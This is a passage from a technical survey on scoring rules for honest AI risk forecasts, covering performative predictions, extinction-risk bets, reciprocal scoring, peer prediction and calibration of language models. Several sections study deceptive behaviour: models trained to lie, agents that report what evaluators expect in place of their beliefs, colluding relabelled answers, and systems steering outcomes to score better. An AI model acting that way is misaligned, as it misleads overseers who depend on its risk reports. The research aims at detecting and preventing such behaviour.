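With two outcomes, however, a designer can make the error as small as desired. For a score built from Savage's convex curve $G$, the error becomes

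$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential curve $G(r)=e^{-Kr}$. The ratio $G'/G''$ is then $-1/K$ everywhere, so the error is at most $L/K$. With $K=50$, the system in the precaution example reports 7.3%, and the risk after the report is 6.3%.

The drawback is that the incentive is extremely uneven. With $K=50$, the penalty for a small error is about 150 times as large near a report of zero as near 10%. Cutting the error to a tenth of a percentage point requires $K=500$, which raises that ratio to about $5\times10^{21}$. They prove that every score this accurate is exponentially uneven in this way.

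With three or more outcomes, any given strength of influence can cause some amount of error that no proper score can rule out, however uneven the score is. For weak influences, this error is roughly proportional to the influence. A question about one event, such as whether harm will exceed a threshold, is therefore easier to protect than a question about the whole distribution of harm.

There may also be several honest reports. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the prediction. Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted. The 10% and 90% reports have the same expected Brier penalty, so the score gives the system no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely. The curve $e^{-Kr}$ favors the lowest honest report, but the increasing curve $e^{Kr}$ would favor the highest.

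In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also studies the case of two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

Another approach is to change how the system improves its reports. A training procedure can hold the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the report, then collect new outcomes and repeat. In the precaution example, a report of 10% leads to a risk of 5%, so the next report is 5%. That leads to a risk of 7.5%, and the reports eventually settle at 6.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. There is no such guarantee for a procedure that rewards each report for the outcome it brings about.

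### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no honest report exists, because the report itself changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 8%, but any report above 5% makes people take precautions that cut it to 1%. A report of 5% or less is then too low, and any higher report is too high. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast that leads to social distancing and so prevents the predicted cases.

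They recommend asking for a separate forecast for each response. Here, the system would report 8% without precautions and 1% with them. Both forecasts can be true if the report affects the harm only through the response and no hidden cause affects both the response and the harm.

But people observe the outcome only for the response they choose. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25, and people choose the option with the higher forecast. If the system reports both truthfully, people choose the first option and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it reports 0.20 for the first option, people choose the second, so they never test the false forecast, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest can prevent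 this for every way forecasts might influence the choice.

Decision scoring rules are designed for forecasts that guide a choice. One such rule from Oesterheld and Conitzer gives the system a reward equal to the outcome's value to the decision maker. If a success is worth 1, truthful forecasts earn 0.5 on average and the false one earns 0.25. The system then has no reason to steer people towards the worse option, but it could also report 0.9 and 0.3 for the same expected reward, because the forecasts affect the reward only through the choice.

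To get accurate numbers as well, Boeken and colleagues add a small strictly proper score for the chosen option. It must be too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two options, so the designer has to know how small that difference can be. Adding 0.2 times one minus the Brier penalty gives the truthful system 0.65 and the one that reports falsely 0.41. The system still has no strict incentive to forecast the rejected option accurately. Boeken and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if people always choose the option that looks best.

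People can instead choose at random, giving every option some chance of being picked and dividing the system's score by the chance of the option chosen. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2011, and it gives the system a reason to forecast every option truthfully. But people must carry out whichever option is drawn, and few would accept even a 1 in 1,000 chance of going ahead with a deployment that looked catastrophic.

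Honest forecasts can also lead to a bad choice if people ask about the wrong outcomes. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), a decision maker chooses between old software and an update, and values four outcomes at 10 (exceeds target), 9 (meets target), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). Suppose the old software meets its target half the time and otherwise has a minor failure, while the update exceeds its target 65% of the time and otherwise has a major failure. The old software has the higher expected value, 7 against 6.5. But if the decision maker asks only about success and failure, and assumes that both kinds of success are equally likely and both kinds of failure are too, the update appears to have the higher expected value, 7.05 against 6.

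Boeken and colleagues offer another solution, which removes the incentive to make outcomes predictable. It requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same report and the same response. For two outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, each 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, their estimate reduces to the penalty

$$(r-y_1)(r-y_2).$$

The expected penalty is $(r-f(r))^2$, which depends only on the report's inaccuracy. In the precaution example, only the honest report of 6.7% has an expected penalty of zero. In the bank example, all three honest reports do, so the system gains nothing by steering readers towards one of them. The method suits frequent, smaller harms, where one warning can cover many similar deployments, but not a disaster that could happen only once.

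## Risks whose outcome cannot be scored

Even a reporter that cares only about its score has no incentive to reveal a risk if the catastrophe would prevent anyone from computing that score. Human extinction is the clearest case. People can instead reward the reporter in advance or score it against something they can observe in time, but each alternative needs an assumption that ordinary scoring rules don't.

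### When every report earns the same in the catastrophe

Let $p$ be the system's probability of catastrophe and $r$ its report, which can be one number or a whole distribution. If the world survives with outcome $y$, the reporter gets $u(r,y)$. In the catastrophe it gets $c$, whatever it reported. Its expected payoff is

$$p\,c+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(r,Y)\mid\text{no catastrophe}\big].$$

The report affects only the last expectation, which doesn't depend on $p$, so the same report is best for every $p$ below 1. A system that puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and a system that puts it at 90% have the same best report, provided they agree about what happens if the world survives. Larger rewards don't change this, because they only multiply $u$.

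Suppose a harm of 1,000 in the four-outcome example would end all scoring. Under a strictly proper score, the system then does best to report 90.5% for no harm, 8.0% for a harm of 10, 1.5% for a harm of 100 and zero for a harm of 1,000. These are its true beliefs conditional on the catastrophe not happening. Training data have the same gap, because no historical record includes a case of human extinction. A loss computed on past cases is therefore lowest when the predicted probability of extinction is zero.

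### Paying before the outcome

One way around the problem is to pay the pessimist first. Caplan (2017), an economist, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, and Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking the Earth on that date. Yudkowsky has extra money to spend in the meantime, and Caplan is owed money only if humans survive, so that the debt can still be collected.

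Let $v$ be the value to the pessimist of a dollar today, measured in inflation-adjusted dollars at the repayment date. Taking $100 now and owing $200 later is worthwhile if $100v$ exceeds $200(1-p)$, which means

$$p>1-\frac{v}{2}.$$

The lowest probability at which the pessimist should accept depends heavily on the real interest rate that the pessimist could otherwise earn or would have to pay:

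| Real interest rate | Value of $1 after 13 years | Lowest $p$ at which the bet pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | 50% |
| 2% | $1.29 | 35% |
| 4% | $1.67 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $2.01 | 0 |

Caplan sees the bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate $100 would double without any bet. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asks how it differs from any other loan. The discussion of an older proposal, *Betting on bad futures*, likewise concludes that people who expect the world to end soon should borrow and others should lend. Yudkowsky's acceptance is also weak evidence of a belief, because he had lost two large bets in 2016, wanted to exploit Caplan's record of winning, and commented that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a later bet in which Caplan paid $250 for a promise of $500.

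A single bet gives only a bound on $p$, but a designer can turn the Brier score into a prepaid version that asks for the number itself. The reporter receives $r-\tfrac12r^2$ now and repays $r$ if the world survives. If money is worth the same at both dates, the expected gain is

$$r-\tfrac12r^2-(1-p)\,r=p\,r-\tfrac12r^2,$$

which is highest at $r=p$. The catastrophe no longer matters for payment, because the only transfer that depends on the outcome happens when people are alive to make it.

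However, if money now is worth $v$ times as much as money later, the best report becomes $1-(1-p)/v$. If the reporter believes the risk is 0.005, a $v$ of 1.01 raises the best report to about 0.015, three times its belief, and a $v$ of 0.99 lowers it to zero. Prepayment therefore works reasonably well for large disagreements, but measuring a risk of half a percent would require knowing $v$ over many years to within a small fraction of a percent.

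The value of being paid up front also depends on what the pessimist can do with the money. Setting aside enough to guarantee repayment leaves nothing extra to spend before the end, while spending it exposes the optimist to a risk of default. One commenter on Caplan's post points out that this risk may be related to how strongly Yudkowsky believes in the danger. Even if humanity survives, the repayment may not be meaningful. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that an extreme utopia or dystopia could change the bettors or the currency beyond recognition. If advanced AI made everyone rich, for example, repaying $200 would be a trivial burden for the pessimist, so the bet would be attractive even to someone who didn't fear extinction.

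Rewarding an AI system in advance and having it return the reward later would work only if the system still existed at the later date, valued reward at both dates and could not avoid returning it. Training with a loss function meets none of these conditions.

### Scoring against other people's forecasts

An evaluator can score the report against a proxy that people can observe soon, instead of the outcome itself. Under squared error, the reporter then does best by reporting its expected value for the proxy. This equals its probability of the event only if it expects the proxy to match the outcome on average.

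Reciprocal scoring uses the judgment of other forecasters as the proxy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend dividing forecasters with strong track records into two independent groups and rewarding each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters can receive their scores within days, even for a question about the next century.

The obvious danger is that people can agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next hundred years. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the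 serious modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

#### If the group is wrong

If the other group is wrong in a predictable way, the method rewards a forecaster for predicting its mistake. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% but expects the other group's median to be 0.4% maximizes the reward by answering 0.4%.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with excellent records are unlikely to expect bias from others with equally good records. They also consider a forecaster who knows something the other team may not. If each of that team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This is less reassuring if the information is hard to understand or unpopular, because the 50 chances are then not independent.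 Even if one person finds it, the team's median may not move.

They also offer a model in which forecasters care about both the truth and matching the average forecast. Each forecaster gets an independent, unbiased signal of the truth and has no other information. Her best guess of the others' average is then her own estimate, so she does best by reporting it honestly. But this result depends on forecasters having no shared prior. Suppose instead that they all start from the same prior estimate, that each private signal is exactly as informative as that prior, and that both are normally distributed. An honest forecaster would move halfway from the prior towards her signal. If she cares equally about truth and agreement, and everyone follows the same linear rule, she moves only a third of the way. If she cares only about agreement, she doesn't move at all. This is a serious problem for forecasts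 of existential risk, because forecasters share many background opinions and have little direct evidence.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only to the extent that they reduce noise and bias and help predict outcomes that people can check.

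#### Evidence from questions with answers

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten short-term questions about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes under a Brier score, the reciprocal scoring group competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and a control group received no reward for accuracy. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with the Brier score, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable.

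That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people when the panel they are trying to match is well informed, but weaker evidence about tails. Participants also gave five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, and each was judged by its squared distance from the outcome. Under that penalty, the best answer to all five questions is the mean, so an honest forecaster loses points for reporting a wide range. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on this measure, but that doesn't show which group reported its tails more honestly.

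### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts. They made individual forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams over four stages, with prizes for persuasive explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median probabilities for AI by 2100:

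| Group | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| All AI experts | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters with the top fifth of reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| AI experts with the top fifth of reciprocal scores | 0.24% | 3% |

For questions about dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended on these predictions. As Hadshar describes the design, the score therefore gave participants a reason to understand the group's views, but no direct reason to state their own beliefs truthfully. The medians of 0.38% and 3% come from the participants' own forecasts.

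The people with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, which could mean that better forecasters are less worried. Hadshar also suggests that a high score may partly reflect familiarity. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

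In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped develop reciprocal scoring, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The interview also describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. One group put it at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely converged. The researchers then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the groups together, but the best one was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. This makes it hard to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, which is the main check that defenders of reciprocal scoring propose.

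### Peer-based scoring for language models

A better-informed forecaster can be a more suitable proxy than a group of equals. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters report one after another and stop at random. They pay almost everyone according to how well their reports match the final one, using the formula of the log score with the final report $z$ in place of the outcome:

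$$-z\ln r-(1-z)\ln(1-r).$$

The earlier forecaster's expected score depends on the final forecaster's report $z$ only through $\mathbb{E}[z]$. If the final forecaster is honest, shares the earlier forecaster's prior and has all her information and more, the earlier forecaster should expect $z$ to equal her own probability on average. If she expected it to be higher, she would already have reason to raise her own. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium under these conditions.

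The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical that such markets will work. It compares them to a bubble, because no outside value constrains the price. In one apparent success, researchers settled a market about scientific replications at its final prices, but the survey dismisses this result because the participants had thought that real outcomes would settle the market.

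Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related idea to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, then estimates how likely another model is to give its particular answer. The source's reward is

$$\ln\Pr(\text{other answer}\mid\text{source answer})-\ln\Pr(\text{other answer}).$$

If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns $\ln2.5$, or about 0.92. A source that always gives the same answer earns nothing.

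In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it further on peer-prediction scores. The further training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. When they used the scores to identify deceptive models, peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times, while direct judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size.

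The researchers could confirm these impressive results because they had correct answers to the test questions, which they withheld from the method. In theory, if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. If their priors differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population. With four possible answers, a combined bound of 2 on how much the priors vary, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,500 of each as sufficient. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Smaller numbers may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

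It also doesn't cover models that coordinate their lies. Some peer scores can't distinguish the truth from a consistent reversal of it. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that its measure of shared information is highest for truthful answers, but relabelled answers tie with them, so a model that always swaps "dangerous" and "safe" would get the same reward as an honest one. Models trained on similar text can also predict one another because they have learned the same opinions, and a peer score rewards this just as it rewards shared knowledge of the actual risk.

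### Calibration without correct answers

A model's stated confidence can sometimes be improved without access to the correct answers, but only if another source of confidence is more reliable. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strong model whose probabilities are unreliable and a weaker reference model that is calibrated.

In Kong and colleagues' example, the strong model gives a probability of 10% in half the cases and 70% in the rest, for an average of 40%. The reference model always gives 50%. If the reference model is calibrated, the strong model's forecasts must be too low on average. The smallest correction under squared error adds 10 percentage points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%. This lowers the average Brier penalty by 0.01, whichever cases turn out positive. They prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind is possible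 exactly when the two models' forecasts could not both be calibrated.

The researchers tested the method on three families of 8-billion-parameter models. In each family, the reference was the original model, and the strong model was the version trained to follow instructions, which is more accurate but overconfident. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one model's calibration error (the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 0.166 to 0.022. Another's fell from 0.253 to 0.134, a smaller improvement that the researchers attribute to a less informative reference. The method also tolerates some error in the reference if the two models disagree enough.

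Other methods train a model using its own outputs. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) asks a model whether its answer is correct and trains its stated confidence on the probability it gives to "True". That probability tends to be more accurate than the stated confidence. This training reduced calibration error by 56–78% in four small models. *TTCL* (2026) trains a model on signals from several of its own responses and reports better accuracy and calibration.

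Researchers checked all these methods on questions with known answers, and the methods mostly concern the chance that an answer is correct. To apply them to extinction, people would need a reference that they know to be calibrated about extinction, and they don't have one. A model that gives a risk of 0.1% in all of a hundred responses is consistent, but it could be wrong every time.

### Questions the trainers cannot check

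Even perfect feedback on every question that trainers can check doesn't guarantee honest answers to the rest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an AI agent that answers questions about facts, some of which the trainers cannot observe. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable.

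Suppose an engineer trains an agent to say whether code is correct, and judges every training example correctly. One possible agent says what it believes about the code. Another, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, says what it expects the engineer to conclude. Both give the same answers in training, so they earn the same reward. If a later program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, the first agent reports the fault and the second says the code is correct. A training method that selects agents only by their training performance may produce either one.

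The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under the theorem's assumptions, every agent that maximizes its reward across all conditions is then an evaluation simulator.

The result for perfect feedback is more limited than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an agent trained this way might still be honest. The proof assumes that training does not select among highly capable agents. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, and nobody has shown whether this bias helps produce honest agents. The theorem also covers only feedback on behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on a model's internal workings might help.

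#### From assertions to probabilities

The theorem covers assertions such as "the code is correct", not probabilities. Under its definition of honesty, an agent that gives extinction a 40% chance is honest if it says extinction will not happen.

The argument about perfect feedback still applies to probabilities. Suppose the trainers score the probability of a fault with a strictly proper rule, using the engineer's verdict as the outcome. If the verdict always matches the truth in training, the probability of a fault and the probability that the engineer finds one are the same, so both agents again get the same score. On the program with the subtle fault, the agent that reports the probability of a fault might say 90%, while the agent that reports the probability that the engineer finds one might say 2%. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the agent's probability for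 the scored event the best report, and both agents report that probability in training.

Imperfect feedback causes more trouble for probabilities than for assertions. If the engineer misses 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm, an agent that believes a fault has probability 5% scores best by reporting 1%. If instead 10% of verdicts are reversed at random, the more probable answer stays the same, so an honest assertion is still best, but the best probability to report rises from 5% to 14%. Trainers who know the error rate can correct for it, as with the noisy records discussed earlier.

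For extinction, trainers have no error rate to correct, because they have no verdicts they can compare with the truth. They can train a system on smaller harms, but its probability of extinction is then an extrapolation. Good scores on the smaller harms don't show whether the system extrapolates from what it believes or from what its evaluators would find plausible.

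## What language models report when they are scored

Under a strictly proper score, the truth is the best answer, but a language model can miss it without any motive to mislead. Its training may have ended too early, contained too few rare events, or taught habits that don't carry over to new questions. Only experiments can show how well a model reports, and what their results mean depends on how researchers used the score. Using the score as a training reward changes the model. Mentioning it in a prompt gives the model information, but a bad score usually has no consequences for the model. Applying it afterwards only measures the answers.

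### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made a model state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

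$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since this rises with $p$, the model also does best to give the answer it considers most probable. Kong and colleagues describe the same formula as a strictly proper loss for an answer and its confidence together.

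The log score fails in this role. With a log penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported truthfully, scores $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence scores 0. The model therefore scores better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger reward for correctness lowers this cut-off but never removes it.

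Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed to be sure of the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and six other question sets.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
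|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty has a calibration error of 0.37, which is the figure in the second row. The Brier term removed almost all of this error on similar questions but left a large error on the other sets. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 with the Brier term and 0.26 without it.

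Newer general-purpose models do much better than the original Qwen model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5, compared with 0.053 for a single human tester. These models answered 58% to 77% of the questions correctly, so the results provide little evidence about their calibration for probabilities close to zero.

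### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each with a different strictly proper reward. They tested the copies on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes". Forecasting 28.5% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.204.

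| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The two beta scores differ in where Savage's convex function curves most sharply, and so in which errors they penalize most. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%. Its weight at 0.5% is about a trillionth of its weight at 50%, so the reward for reporting 0.5% instead of 1% is practically zero. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, but its weight peaks at 12.5%. At 0.5% it has only about a third of the weight of a Brier score with the same total weight, which makes it a poor choice for scoring predictions of catastrophes.

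The model could not have learned much about very rare events from the experiment. Turtel and colleagues treated every forecast below 0.001 as 0.001, so a forecast of 1 in a million scored the same as one of 1 in 1,000. Training used 200 batches of 32 questions, so even if every question had concerned an event with a probability of 0.005, only about 32 of the events would have happened. The main comparison used one training run per score, and the small differences in accuracy between the log and Brier versions varied across repeated runs.

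Turtel and colleagues had the model make eight forecasts for each question, and training favored those that scored better than the group's average. The usual version of this method also divides each forecast's difference from the average by the spread of scores within the group, which could remove a proper score's incentive to forecast honestly. They dropped that step because it makes the strength of the incentive depend on which forecasts are in the group.

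Dividing by the spread of scores can distort training on rare events. For example, a group might contain two forecasts, 0 and 0.01, for an event with a probability of 0.008. The forecast of 0.01 has the better expected score. But after the division, whichever forecast scores better on the actual outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The forecast of 0 scores better 99.2% of the time, so training pushes the model towards zero.

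### Rewarding a whole distribution

A model can express a distribution over a number by answering the same question many times. If developers reward each answer separately for its squared error, the best answer is the mean every time, and the spread disappears. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead reward $K$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_K$ together, using the CRPS:

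$$-\frac1K\sum_k|x_k-y|+\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_l|x_k-x_l|.$$

The first term rewards answers that are close to the outcome $y$, and the second rewards answers that are far from each other. Each answer's score is the amount it adds to the group's total. If the outcome is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, then 4 and 8 each score 0.36 and 3 scores 0.11. The 8 scores more than the 3, despite being further from the outcome, because it is the only answer above the outcome.

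Park and colleagues trained small Qwen models to predict properties of computer programs and molecules. The models' 90% intervals had an average coverage error of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 after training with squared error. The researchers calculated all three figures after applying the same statistical correction to the spread.

The formula slightly undervalues spread because its double sum includes each answer's distance from itself, which is always zero. This distorts the reward for rare outcomes. Park and colleagues used 12 answers per question. With that many, if a harm is either 0 or 1,000 and the probability of 1,000 is below 1 in 24, a model earns the highest expected reward by never answering 1,000. Dividing by $2K(K-1)$ instead of $2K^2$ fixes this. But even then, if the true probability is 0.005, a model that answers 1,000 at that rate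 would do so at least once in 32 attempts only about 15% of the time.

Asking a model to write out its probabilities takes fewer samples. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains GPT-OSS-20B to forecast which of eight ranges a program's speedup will fall into, and adds a CRPS over the eight probabilities to a reward for choosing the right range. A designer could reserve one range for extreme harms. None of these experiments tested reports of a 99% quantile or an expected shortfall, so it is unclear how well training on the joint scores would work for a language model's written answers.

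### Intervals that are too narrow

Most evidence on numerical tails comes from scores that researchers applied afterwards. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, gave 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers, drawn from news published between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% interval. Every model's intervals were too narrow:

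| Model | Share of answers inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so these figures will soon be out of date. In a version without the search tool, the coverage of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell further short of the target at 95% than at 90%. More reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made little difference to GPT-5.1's.

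Coverage also fell as the true answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, where several covered less than half. Part of this decline may come from the bias described earlier, which arises from grouping cases by their outcomes, but the effect is probably modest because the rough size of an answer is usually clear from the question.

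Qin and Andriushchenko judged the intervals with the interval score, applied to logarithms so that questions with answers in the billions would not dominate. They suggest this score as a future training reward. It would have to be modified for forecasts of harm, because the most common amount of harm is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Small models did worse when asked for higher confidence levels. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now old, on FermiEval. This test asks for estimates, to the nearest power of ten, of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% intervals, 59% when asked for 95% and 64%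 when asked for 99%, so the requested level made almost no difference.

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that each time a model answers, it works from a random slice of its full distribution and treats the slice as the whole. They call this the "perception tunnel". If the slice holds 65% of the probability, coverage cannot rise much above 65%, whatever level people request. The slices would differ between attempts, so people could recover the true 99% interval by asking hundreds of times and taking the 0.5% quantile of the lower limits and the 99.5% quantile of the upper limits. Asking repeatedly is also a simple test of the hypothesis, since a model whose limits barely change between attempts doesn't fit it.

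#### When better models have worse tails

More capable models don't always forecast the tails of a distribution better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention caused a crash. They gave models the growth phase as unlabeled numbers and asked for five quantiles for later dates. More capable models had worse CRPS, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When cases grew linearly before the same kind of crash, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models detected the exponential trend and extended their upper quantiles along it, far above the case counts after the crash.

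A Brier score for a single threshold did not reveal this failure, because its penalty can't exceed 1 even if a forecast is a million times too high. The more capable models got better Brier scores on the same numerical forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues found a similar reversal at long horizons in the strategy game FreeCiv, but an overlapping team did not find one in a later study. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight FreeCiv games 1,000 times, and more capable models gave better numerical forecasts at every horizon. The upper quantiles were now too low: at 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantiles 56% of the time instead of 25%. The direction of tail errors evidently depends on the set-up, so a fixed correction such as doubling every upper quantile could make some forecasts worse.

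### Naming the score in the prompt

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether describing the scoring rule changes a model's answers. Models estimated the probability that a patient had a given condition, with and without a statement that squared error would determine the score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers differed between the two versions about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. The answers from Llama-4 Scout, a smaller model, differed much more.

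We would expect stable answers equally from a model that already reports its belief and from one that ignores the score. Naming the statistic had a clearer effect in QuantSightBench. Asking explicitly for a 90% interval, instead of leaving the level open, raised coverage from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.

#### Do decisions fit the stated probabilities?

Yamin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the stated probabilities explain models' decisions. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the same patient's case and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model states a 30% risk for 100 patients but diagnoses the condition in 20 of them. If those 20 have the condition more often than the other 80, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability leaves out.

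This happened for every model on all four medical tasks. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers used it to predict each patient's true condition, then added the model's choice as a second predictor. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The strongest models' stated probabilities were fairly good summaries of what guided their decisions.

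A second test checks whether choices move in a consistent direction as the stated risk rises. Of the 16 combinations of model and task, 9 passed clearly, 6 were borderline and 1 failed. The only assumption either test needs about the model's preferences is that they do not depend directly on the patient's details.

The models did worse on ordinary probability arithmetic. If 40% of patients exercise, and a model gives a risk of 5% for those who do and 10% for those who don't, its overall risk should be 8%. The models' answers usually missed such totals by much more than a statistical model's did. Models that passed the decision tests were no more likely to do this arithmetic well.

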